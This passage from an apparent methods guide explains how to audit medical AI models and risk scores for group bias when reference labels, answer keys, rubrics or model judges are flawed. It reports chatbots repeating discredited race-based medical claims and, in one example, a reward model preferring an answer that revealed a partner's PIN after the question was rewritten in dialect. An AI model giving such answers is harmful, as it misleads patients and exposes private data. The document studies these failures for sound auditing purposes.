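Sometimes an auditor cannot retest anyone, but an earlier study measured how often the reference is wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Let *r* be the share of a group that the reference records as ill, *s* the reference's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. The true share of people who are ill, *p*, is:

**_p_ = (_r_ − _f_) / (_s_ − _f_)**

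The formula removes the false positives from the recorded cases, then scales up the rest to account for the cases the reference misses. If a reference with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% records 18% of a group as ill, the true share is (18 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 10%.

The same reasoning gives the sensitivity of the audited model, provided that its errors are independent of the reference's. Let *q* be the share of people the model flags and *b* the share whom it flags and the reference records as ill. Then:

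**True sensitivity = (_b_ − _f_·_q_) / (_r_ − _f_)**

In Foody's example of independent errors, *b* is 9%, *q* is 26%, *r* is 18% and *f* is 10%. The observed sensitivity is 50%, and the formula recovers the true value of 80%. The reference's sensitivity does not appear in the formula because cases it misses at random do not change the observed sensitivity.

#### Using one group's error rates for another

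Auditors may apply a reference's error rates to everybody, even though studies often measure those rates in one population. In the invented example below, 10% of each group is ill and the model has a sensitivity of 80% in both groups. The reference detects 90% of cases in both groups, but its false positive rate is 10% in group A and 8% in group B.

| Per 10,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
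| Recorded as ill | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| Flagged by the model | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Recorded as ill and flagged | 900 | 864 |
| Observed sensitivity | 50% | 53% |
| Sensitivity corrected with the group's own rate | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity corrected with group A's rate | 80% | 97% |

Before the correction, the apparent gap was 3 percentage points. With group A's error rate applied to both groups, the estimated gap is 17 points, although there is no true gap. If the reference's false positive rate in group B were 12% instead of 8%, the same mistake would produce a sensitivity of 69% and a gap in the other direction.

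Small errors matter this much because the condition is rare. Half of the recorded cases in group A are false positives. The formula subtracts these and divides by the remainder.

The same problem arises when the error rate comes from a small study, even one of the right group. If 20 of 200 healthy people tested positive, the estimated false positive rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 15%. For group A, a rate of 6% would give a sensitivity of 62%, and any rate above about 12% would give more than 100%. A sensitivity above 100% shows that the error rate is wrong or that the errors are not independent, but a plausible sensitivity does not rule out either problem. An auditor should therefore repeat the correction across the whole confidence interval and report the range of results.

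#### References that only miss cases

Fogliato and colleagues show that the observed false negative rate needs no correction if the reference never labels a healthy person as ill and misses cases at random. Under the same conditions, dividing the observed positive predictive value by the share of cases that the reference catches gives its true value.

They also tried to estimate the share of missed cases from the COMPAS data alone. The method assumes that each racial group includes some people who are certain to reoffend. If a model predicts that the people at highest risk have an 87% chance of re-arrest, and all of them reoffend, the police must miss 13% of reoffenders.

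Four types of model gave estimates of 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for Black defendants. A variant that assumes reoffending is perfectly predictable gave about 55% and 43%. The researchers say that the assumptions probably do not hold and that the models predicted re-arrest poorly, so neither set of figures is a sound basis for a correction. The disagreement shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

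### Comparing imperfect tests with each other

An auditor with no accurate test and no known error rates can still learn something by giving the same people several imperfect tests. Latent class models treat each person's true state as unknown and estimate the error rates that best explain how often the tests agree.

Hui and Walter described the classic version in 1980. It uses two tests in two populations, and *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three assumptions:

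- The disease is more common in one population than in the other.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) in both populations.
- The tests' errors are independent among people with the same true state.

In each population, some people test positive on both tests, some on only the first, some on only the second and some on neither. These four shares add up to 100%, so each population gives three independent numbers, and the two populations together give six. There are also six unknowns (the two tests' sensitivities and specificities and the two populations' disease rates), so the equations have a solution.

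The auditor should find two populations within each demographic group, such as patients from a specialist clinic and patients from general practice, and estimate the error rates for each group separately. If the demographic groups themselves were the two populations, the second assumption would require the tests to work equally well in both groups. The audit is supposed to find out whether they do, and a biased reference by definition does not. With two populations inside each group, the tests still have to work equally well in the clinic and in general practice, which may not be true if the clinic's patients are sicker.

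#### Why shared errors defeat the method

In the simplest case, where neither test gives false positives, the method estimates the first test's sensitivity as the share of the second test's positives that the first test also found.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people are ill and that each test catches 280 of them, a true sensitivity of 70%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 196 | 240 |
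| Only the first test positive | 84 | 40 |
| Only the second test positive | 84 | 40 |
| Ill, but both tests negative | 36 | 80 |
| Estimated sensitivity of each test | 196 / 280 = 70% | 240 / 280 = 86% |
| Estimated number of people who are ill | 400 | 327 |

In the second column, both tests tend to miss the same people. The method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it overestimates both sensitivities and underestimates how many people are ill. This wrong answer fits the data perfectly, and it would also fit a second population with 100 ill people if the tests shared errors in the same proportions. Adding that population would therefore not reveal the mistake.

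If the tests' errors were independent in group A and shared in group B, an audit would report sensitivities of 70% and 86%, even though the tests worked equally well in both groups.

Shared errors are common in medicine. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) points out that most tests detect severe illness more easily than mild illness, and that tests with the same mechanism tend to fail on the same people. People without the disease can also test positive on several tests, for instance because they have a different infection. An AI model trained on the reference's labels is an especially bad choice for the second test.

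#### Can the data reveal shared errors?

With more than two tests, analysts can check whether some pairs agree more often than an independent-errors model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tested these checks on 504,000 simulated data sets in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. Each data set had results from four tests, and tests 1 and 2 shared errors among people who were ill.

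The model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9 percentage points, and in some cases by 40. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time, and about 5% with 5,000 participants.

The most sensitive check detected a problem in 74% of the data sets. But it identified the linked tests, 1 and 2, in only 12% of them, and flagged tests 3 and 4, which were not linked, in 65%. The model attributes the unusually strong agreement between tests 1 and 2 to accuracy, which shifts its other estimates and makes tests 3 and 4 seem to agree more than they should. A stronger link between tests 1 and 2 made the check less likely to identify them. The check worked well mainly when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, and an auditor with two tests that accurate would need the method less.

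Analysts can instead build shared errors into the model, but they have to decide which tests share errors and whether this happens among ill people, healthy people or both. Keddie and colleagues showed how much these choices matter using data on 320 feverish patients in Thailand who had five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. One test involved growing the bacteria in a laboratory, and the other four were blood tests.

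| Assumption about the four blood tests | Estimated sensitivity of culture | Estimated specificity of one blood test (ELISA) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 61% | 97% |
| Shared errors among infected people | 60% | 97% |
| Shared errors among uninfected people | 74% | 88% |
| Shared errors among both | 67% | 95% |

The last model fitted the data best. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether they exist, because allowing for them among infected people reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. The same simulations support using latent class models despite their weaknesses. When the researchers treated culture, an imperfect test, as perfect, they underestimated the specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 percentage points, and none of the 95% intervals for it contained the true value. Wrongly assuming independent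 errors did much less harm.

The best protection in an audit is a test whose errors have different causes from those of the other tests. If the reference is a radiologist's reading and the AI model learned from such readings, a blood result or a later diagnosis could serve as this third test.

### Bounding the gap when the errors are unknown

An auditor with only the recorded labels can ask how large the true gap could be if those labels missed a given number of cases. Fogliato and colleagues developed this approach for risk scores in criminal justice, where arrest is used as a proxy for reoffending and the missed cases are people who reoffended without being arrested. The basic version assumes the police make no false arrests.

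The invented table below shows the shares of one group.

| | Re-arrested | Not re-arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Rated low risk | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The score missed 0.01 of the 0.10 who were re-arrested, an observed false negative rate of 10%. Let *h* be the share of the group who reoffended without being caught. These people belong in the left-hand column, which makes the denominator 0.10 + *h*. The false negative rate is lowest if the score rated all of them high risk, and highest if it rated them all low risk:

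**Lowest = 0.01 / (0.10 + _h_)**

**Highest = (0.01 + _h_) / (0.10 + _h_)**

If 5% of the group are hidden cases, the lowest possible rate is 0.01 / 0.15, or 6.7%, and the highest is 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%. The other measures have similar bounds.

| Measure | Observed | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 10% | 6.7% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 8.2% | 14.1% |
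| Positive predictive value | 43% | 43% | 67% |

The false negative rate has the widest range because the hidden cases would increase the number of reoffenders by half. The hidden cases would make up only a small part of the people who were not re-arrested, so the false positive rate changes less. Without further assumptions, no method can narrow these ranges, because the recorded data are compatible with both ends of each range.

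An auditor can also calculate how many hidden cases would overturn a finding. Suppose a second group has a false negative rate of 20% and no hidden cases, so the score seems to work better in the first group. If the score rated all the first group's hidden cases low risk, hidden cases amounting to 1.25% of that group would make the two rates equal. If the auditor thinks that number is plausible, the observed gap is weak evidence that the score works better in the first group.

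The extremes are usually too pessimistic. In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, hidden cases were spread across the range of scores. If the auditor has reason to believe that between 20% and 80% of the hidden cases had high-risk scores, the false negative rate in the example is between 13% and 33%.

When both groups have hidden cases, the auditor calculates a range for each group and compares the lowest rate in each with the highest rate in the other. Suppose the second group's recorded reoffenders are also 10% of the group, the score missed 30% of them, and another 2% of the group are hidden cases. The second group's false negative rate is between 25% and 42%. The observed gap is 20 points in the first group's favour, but the true gap could be anywhere from 35 points in its favour to 15 points against it.

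#### The COMPAS reanalysis

The earlier COMPAS calculation treated 12% of white defendants as uncaught reoffenders. Some ways of dividing these people between high and low risk would close one of the racial gaps, but each gap would need a different division, so no single division would close them all.

Supporters of COMPAS point out that its score ranks Black and white defendants about equally well, with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. Uncaught reoffenders weaken this defence too. If 5% of white defendants reoffended without being caught, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and if 12% did, anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

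The finding that COMPAS was equally well calibrated for both races is just as sensitive to uncaught reoffenders. In one statistical test, COMPAS could fail if 4% of white defendants were uncaught reoffenders, depending on how they were distributed, and would fail regardless of distribution if 7% were. In a second test, which checked each of the ten score levels separately, 20 uncaught reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail if they all had a score of eight. When the researchers ruled out such concentrations by allowing at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any level to be uncaught, 30 were needed.

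They then applied the method to a risk score built from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. The score appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but it would be well calibrated if about 1,000 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, had gone uncaught. A court that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias could therefore widen the racial difference in how it treats people because of a modest difference in policing.

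Such numbers are more plausible for some offences than for others. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing are not a major factor. An auditor could therefore assume many hidden cases for drug offences and few for violent ones, and calculate a separate range for each.

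Confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a way to audit many overlapping groups at once while limiting false findings. They applied it to COMPAS, checking 58 groups defined by race, sex and age for false positive rates at least 5 percentage points above average, and set the method so that on average no more than 10% of its findings would be false. This guarantee covers chance errors from having only 6,781 defendants, but not errors from differences in who gets caught, because the calculation treats the recorded outcome as the truth.

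### Choosing a method

| What the auditor has | Method | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate retests of a random sample from each group | Weighted count | The retest is accurate, and the auditor knows each person's chance of selection | A few heavily weighted cases make the interval wide |
| A small random sample with accurate labels, and model outputs for many other people | Semi-supervised or prediction-powered estimate | The sample comes from the same pool as the unlabelled people, and each group has its own correction | A narrow interval can hide errors in the "accurate" labels, and small groups give unreliable intervals |
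| Published error rates for the reference | Rogan-Gladen correction | The rates apply to each group, and the model's errors are independent of the reference's | One group's rates can create a false gap in another, especially for rare conditions |
| Two or more imperfect tests on the same people | Latent class model, such as Hui-Walter | Errors are independent, or the auditor knows which tests share them | Shared errors look like accuracy, and the usual checks often blame the wrong tests |
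| Only the recorded labels | Bounds | The auditor can set a limit on the number of hidden cases, and the reference records no false cases | The range may be too wide to show which group the model serves worse |

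## Scoring generative models against answers, rubrics and model judges

A chatbot's answer to a medical question may run to several paragraphs, and two good answers may have few words in common. An auditor cannot subtract one from the other, as with two oxygen readings, and instead scores the answer against an exam key, a clinician's note, a rubric (a written list of criteria) or another model's verdict. Each of these depends on somebody's opinion of what a good answer is, which is easy to overlook because the result is a percentage like any other.

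| Reference | What the auditor compares | How past bias can get in | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or guideline | The model's answer and the published one | The key is older than a correction to medical practice | A model that repeats the old advice |
| Clinician's note or report | The generated text and what a clinician wrote about the same patient | The clinician overlooked illness more often in one group | Illness that both texts leave out |
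| Rubric | The answer and a list of criteria | The criteria fit the patients and country their writers know | Poor answers for everybody else |
| Model judge | The answer and the judge's idea of a good one | The judge learned from similar text and ratings | Mistakes that the model and the judge share |

### Out-of-date answer keys

*MedCalc-Bench* (2024) is a set of questions that require a model to calculate a medical score or apply a formula using a patient description. Its worked answer for the MDRD equation, a kidney formula older than the CKD-EPI ones, includes a race coefficient. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) includes a question on the same equation with the instruction to "use the MDRD GFR Equation for Blacks" if the patient is Black, a version that multiplies the result by 1.212.

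The patient in the printed question is a white man of 73 with a creatinine of 1.4, and the correct answer is 49.7. For a Black man with the same age and blood result, the correct answer would be 60.2, just above the usual cut-off for kidney disease. *MedCalc-Bench* accepts answers within 5% of the key. A model that left out the race multiplier would be right about the white man and wrong about the Black man, so an audit by race would report that it works worse for Black patients. A model that applied the multiplier, which has since been abandoned, would get full marks in both groups. Because the question names the equation, the key is a fair test of whether a model can follow instructions, but a poor test of whether it gives good advice about kidneys.

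Other questions don't specify which version of an equation to use. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) lists conflicts between the 2009 and 2021 kidney equations among the main reasons for wrong answers. For the two 50-year-old men in the earlier kidney example, the equations differ by 6% to 9%, so an answer calculated with one is marked wrong if the reference answer uses the other.

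Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code for all 55 of the benchmark's calculators and fixed more than 20 errors, some of which affected only one group. The code for the 2021 kidney equation used the constant 0.7 for men instead of 0.9, which makes the result about 26% too low for men whose creatinine is above 0.9. If the test answers came from this code, a model that calculated perfectly would be marked wrong only on men. Another error, a misspelled word, removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

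The summary of errors does not include the MDRD race multiplier. The check compared each calculator with its original publication, which contained the multiplier, and this kind of check does not detect that a source is out of date.

Many answer keys may be wrong in the clinical benchmark examined in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025). Five copies of an AI agent reviewed the 1,047 test answers, and at least four copies flagged each of 279 answers (26.6%) as suspicious. Physicians agreed with the agents in all seven cases they reviewed, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often the agents were right.

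Average scores can hide the effect of bad answer keys on one group. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a model to check the keys of 612 medical exam questions, most of them chosen because leading models disagreed or all failed. A second reviewer tried to defend each key that the first one doubted, and 125 objections survived. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. Bad keys can therefore have little effect on a ranking of models but may still distort a subgroup audit, which can depend on a handful of questions. If 20 of 500 questions concern Black patients and five of those have an outdated key, an up-to-date model loses one point overall and 25 points in that group.

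It is hard to predict whether an outdated answer key will raise or lower a model's score. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had changed its conclusion. They asked eight models each question and scored the answers against both the old and new conclusions. Six models scored higher against the old conclusions, though for some the difference was small. Depending on the model, 32% to 41% of answers matched the outdated conclusion. The researchers suggest this is because older reviews have had more time to spread across the web, and they confirmed the wider spread in the public training data of one model.

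*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Models' accuracy on questions about what earlier versions of medical guidelines had recommended was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. The two results are compatible because these questions, unlike the Cochrane questions, named the year of the guideline. An old answer key will lower the scores of models that know the new advice better and raise the scores of models that fall back on the old advice. Scoring the same answers against both the old and new keys, as Vladika and colleagues did, shows which is happening.

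An auditor can start with the dates when official advice changed. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* dates the change to 2021 for kidney and obstetric calculators and to 2023 for the lung norm. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, describes a similar move in cardiology, from 2013 risk equations that use race to a newer race-free set, PREVENT.

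### Chatbots that repeated race-based formulas

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chatbots repeat the old race-based formulas. The study put nine questions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

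When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race, whether or not the question mentioned it, and justified this with false statements about Black people's muscle mass. On lung capacity, the chatbots gave race-based answers only when the question was about a Black man or woman. All four chatbots gave false information about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people, but correctly said that the two groups do not differ in brain size. Some errors appeared in only one or two of the five attempts at a question, so a test that asked each question once could have missed them.

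Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how much race changes a model's estimate of kidney function. They invented 20,000 patients with random combinations of age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each patient's filtration rate. They then fitted the CKD-EPI formula to the answers to find the multiplier each model was in effect applying to Black patients.

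| | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 CKD-EPI equation | 1.159 |
| 2021 CKD-EPI equation | None |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the 2009 multiplier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure is closer to the MDRD equation's 1.212, though this could be a coincidence. The method does not need an answer key, because it compares a model's answers about Black patients with its answers about white patients. GPT-4's average estimate was 111.7, compared with 92.7 from the 2021 equation, so a model can use race consistently and still calculate badly.

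All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the nine questions on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how many of them still give these answers. Tests of related behaviour have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) used 36,000 invented patient descriptions and found that two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, often repeated racial and gender stereotypes about who gets common diseases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews studies of pain treatment and concludes that older models show more bias than newer ones.

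### Clinicians' notes and reports

Developers often test a model that writes radiology reports or summarises hospital records by comparing its text with what a clinician wrote. The simplest scores count the words the two texts share, so they can be high even when the model's text means the opposite. If the radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation or pleural effusion" and the model writes "Focal consolidation and pleural effusion", four of the model's five words match. More careful methods extract the findings from both texts and compare those.

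Even when findings are compared perfectly, the score depends on what the clinician noticed. In the invented example below, 100 patients in each group have a lesion that is visible on the X-ray, and radiologists mentioned 90 of the lesions in group A and 70 in group B. One model reports only the lesions the radiologists mentioned, and the other reports every lesion.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
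| Lesions in the radiologists' reports | 90 | 70 |
| Copying model: lesions reported | 90 | 70 |
| Copying model: agreement with the reports | 100% | 100% |
| Better model: lesions reported | 100 | 100 |
| Better model: lesions with no match in the reports | 10% | 30% |

Developers call a statement with no basis in the source a hallucination, so an auditor would conclude that the better model invents three times as many lesions in group B as in group A. The copying model would pass the audit, although it misses 30% of the lesions in group B and 10% in group A.

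Skin lesion labels are probably a real example. *From Algorithm to Bedside* points out that the dermatologists who label training images are less accurate on dark skin.

Programs that turn notes into questions and answers can add their own mistakes. An emergency physician reviewed the answers to 120 questions from *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set built from hospital records. The reference answer was at fault in 63% of the cases where the automatic scorer had wrongly rejected a model's answer. The program that generated the reference answers had confused drugs that patients received in hospital with those they took home. It had also treated "history of" a disease as meaning that the disease was over, which made 56.7% of the answers on patients' histories wrong. These mistakes would affect older people more if, for example, their notes contain more past illnesses. Nobody has compared the error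 rates by group.

Comparing a report with a reference text also does little to detect what a model adds, because a single invented sentence hardly lowers a score that counts shared words in a long report. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* had GPT-3.5 write reports on 200 patients and varied the patient's race. In 16 of the 200, the model changed the patient's history in a biased way, for instance by adding a safari trip to South Africa for Black men.

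### How HealthBench scores an answer

A rubric avoids the problem of matching one text to another. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the most widely discussed example in medicine. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) adds that the physicians had worked in 60 countries and that HealthBench sorts its results into seven themes and five aspects of quality.

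Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative for something an answer should not do. The score for an answer is:

**Score = points earned / total points for the positive criteria**

Suppose somebody asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for advising an emergency call and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtracts 8 for suggesting that the person wait until morning. An answer that only advises the emergency call gets 10 out of 15, or 67%. One that also suggests waiting gets 2 out of 15, or 13%.

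Physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 grades answers against each one. OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its grades with physicians' grades on the same answers. This comparison shows how well the grader applies the criteria on average. It does not test the criteria themselves, and a good average can hide poor agreement on one group of patients.

The standard results are broken down by theme and aspect of quality, not by patient group, so they don't show whether a model serves women or Black patients worse. An auditor could sort the conversations by what they reveal about the patient, but comparing the groups would mean little because their conversations cover different questions and have different rubrics. A lower score for older patients might only mean that their questions were harder.

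#### Whose medicine the criteria describe

*GAPS* (2025), which describes a competing test, criticises HealthBench for not justifying the weight of each criterion or linking it to the strength of the medical evidence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a similar critique by Kenyan researchers, who also say that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases and assumes Western medical practice. They proposed basing the criteria on clinical guidelines instead, but have not tested the idea.

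*Position* (2026) offers some evidence against the first objection. The paper compares the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later version based on clinicians' chats, with medical guidelines. After removing 150 criteria about matters such as formatting, it finds guideline support for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. Guidelines contradicted only 28. A language model did most of the matching, and the paper lowers its estimate to 86% to allow for the model's mistakes. Guideline support does not guarantee that a criterion is sound, because before 2021 guidelines would also have supported one that required the race multiplier.

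There is stronger evidence that the criteria fit some countries better than others. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that nearly 17% of HealthBench's scenarios and 60% of its criteria needed changes or did not fit the Japanese health system at all. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a clinician-reviewed Japanese adaptation.

In India, the developers of Myna Bolo, a chatbot on sexual and reproductive health, tested it with HealthBench. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) reports that correct answers about Indian laws and prices lost points because the criteria were based on US law and dollar costs. The criteria also favoured detailed answers, while many of the chatbot's users have limited literacy and wanted short instructions, especially when time was short, as with emergency contraception. An audit that used this rubric to compare users by education could give the highest scores to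 the answers that less educated users find hardest to use. The researchers still found HealthBench useful as a starting point and suggest adding checks labelled with a date and region.

### When groups of raters disagree

Google researchers Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) designed tests for harm to disadvantaged groups in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*. They wrote or generated EquityMedQA, a set of 4,619 questions that are likely to draw biased answers. Their rubric covers six kinds of bias, including stereotyping, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to correct a prejudiced assumption in the question. Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the US public rated answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical model.

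How much physicians and equity experts disagreed depended on the questions. On the EquityMedQA questions, physicians found bias in 14.1% of answers and equity experts in 12.6%. On a mix of 240 ordinary and provocative questions, with three ratings of each answer from each group, physicians found bias in 7.8% and equity experts in 22.0%. The public reported bias more often than either group. Younger participants reported it more often than older ones, and Black participants more often than white ones, but men and women did not differ significantly.

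Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look for biological explanations of illness, equity experts for social and historical ones, and the public for what matches their own experience. The public may also have reported bias out of caution when they lacked the expertise a question needed. The study has no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it cannot show which group was right. An audit using only physicians would have reported about a third as much bias on the mixed questions as one using only equity experts.

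More raters do not help if none of them knows the relevant fact. Med-PaLM 2 also answered Omiye's nine questions, with five physicians and five equity experts rating each answer. Most of them did not report bias when the model recommended kidney calculators that use race. When it repeated the myth about skin thickness, only one physician and one equity expert noticed. Physicians spent a median of about a minute on each rating, which may partly explain why they missed these problems.

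The way an auditor combines ratings also affects how much bias the audit finds. Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of noticing a particular kind of bias. With five independent raters, the chance that at least one notices is 67%, but the chance that three or more notice is only 6%, so majority voting would miss nearly every case. In the study, rater groups differed more when a single report was enough to count an answer as biased than under majority voting. However, a threshold that low also counts every careless report.

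### Models that judge other models

Human ratings are slow, so developers increasingly use a language model to judge the answers. Some judges score each answer, and others choose the better of two.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a model judge's scores change with the order of the criteria, the labels used for the scores, and the score attached to an example answer. Slightly different instructions for two groups of patients could therefore create a gap between their scores, so an auditor has to use identical instructions for both.

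#### Dialect and language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models, which are judges that developers use to train chatbots. Each test item has a question and two answers, one marked as better. The researchers used rules to translate 1,843 items from mainstream English into African American English and checked how often each judge still preferred the better answer. All 17 did worse in African American English, by 4 percentage points on average and up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

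In one case the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", and the judge correctly preferred a refusal. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that gave a PIN.

The study does not prove that judges dislike African American English as people write it. All 17 judges preferred mainstream English to the translated text, but speakers of the dialect rated such translations as only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5), so the judges may have been reacting partly to awkward wording. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six judges significantly preferred the mainstream version and nine the African American English one. The researchers also kept the original verdict on which answer was better after translation, without asking speakers of the dialect whether they agreed, so the 4-point drop could be too large or too small.

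*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that judging two texts together increases dialect bias. Model judges can also prefer one language to another, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines whether this is only a case of their known preference for predictable text. Text in a common language or dialect is usually more predictable to a model because the model was trained on more of it.

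Most of this evidence concerns how a text is written. There is less evidence on whether a judge scores an answer differently when the patient's race or sex is stated, so an auditor who needs to know will have to test the judge they are using.

#### Why the judge and the model make the same mistakes

The judge and the audited model were usually trained on much of the same text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favored standard English continuations even for passages written in African American English. A judge with the same tendency will not penalize a chatbot for answering this way. The same applies to an old kidney formula that appears many times in both models' training data.

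In the invented example below, a chatbot answers 200 questions from each group. The judge accepts every good answer, but it also accepts most of the bad answers in group B because it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 | 200 |
| Bad answers | 20 | 60 |
| Bad answers that the judge rejects | 18 | 24 |
| Error rate according to the judge | 9% | 12% |
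| True error rate | 10% | 30% |

The judge's scores show a gap of 3 percentage points, but the true gap is 20. Replacing the judge with one from another company may not help much if both models learned from the same websites and textbooks.

A judge can agree closely with human raters overall and still be unreliable for a subgroup. If it agrees with them on 95% of the answers to questions in standard English and 60% of those in a dialect, and a tenth of the questions are in the dialect, overall agreement is 91.5%. A judge can also reproduce the raters' own errors. One that agreed perfectly with the raters of Med-PaLM 2 would approve of kidney calculators that use race.

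Models that check answer keys have the same weakness. In *From Small to Large*, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on an answer other than the official one for 94 of the questions that all twelve missed. Model reviewers rejected the official answer in 59 of these cases. Those official answers may well have been wrong, but the reviewers could have shared a misconception with the twelve models.

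### The auditor's checks

The following checks apply to any test that scores free text:

1. Record the source and date of every answer key and criterion. For anything older than a change in official advice, write a corrected key and score the same answers against both.
2. Find the criteria that assume a particular country, law, price or level of education, and ask clinicians and patients from the affected groups whether they agree with them.
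3. Choose raters from those groups and include somebody with specialist knowledge of each subject, such as a kidney doctor for kidney questions.
4. Ask each question several times and count how often the answer is bad.
5. Report how often each group of raters found a problem, and how often a single rater did, next to any average or majority vote.
6. Have people score a random sample of answers from each patient group without seeing the judge's verdict, and use it to correct the judge's score for that group.

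As with the prediction-powered estimates described earlier, the last step needs a separate correction for each group. In the invented example, the correction adds 1 percentage point to the error rate estimated by the judge in group A and 18 points in group B.

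## Testing generative models by changing only the patient's group

Answer keys, rubrics and model judges can all carry old biases into an audit. A swap test avoids them by comparing a model's answers with each other. The auditor gives the model the same case twice, changing only the patient's stated group, and checks whether the advice changes.

### How a swap test works

1. Choose a set of cases and remove any mention of the patient's group.
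2. Make copies of each case that differ in one phrase, such as the patient's race, sex or income. To test dialect, keep the facts and rewrite the patient's words.
3. Ask the same question about every copy, with a fixed list of possible answers.
4. Put each copy to the model several times, because its answers vary at random.
5. As controls, repeat the unchanged case and also reword it without changing the meaning.
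6. Compare the average recommendation for each group across all the cases.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses this design for emergency patients. Each copy adds one phrase to the original description, for instance that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance, and keeps the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings the same.

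An auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers to run the test, so it can cover thousands of cases without paying experts to label them. The test also holds the illness constant, because the two patients in a swap differ only in their stated race, whereas Black and white patients in hospital records differ in many other ways.

### Telling a group effect from ordinary variation

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a model ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate varied by type of decision, from 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

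An auditor might subtract this background rate from the share of answers that change when the group changes, but that hides most of a real effect. If *p* and *q* are the model's chances of recommending a treatment to the two versions of a patient, then:

**Expected share of changed answers = background rate + (*p* − *q*)²**

The background rate is how often two answers about the same version of the patient differ, averaged over the two versions. Suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller in 50% of its answers about a white patient and 60% of its answers about an otherwise identical Black patient. Two answers about the white patient will differ 50% of the time, and two about the Black patient 48%, so the background rate is 49%. An answer about the white patient will differ from an answer about the Black patient 50% of the time, so the ten-point difference in treatment raises the rate only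 one point above background.
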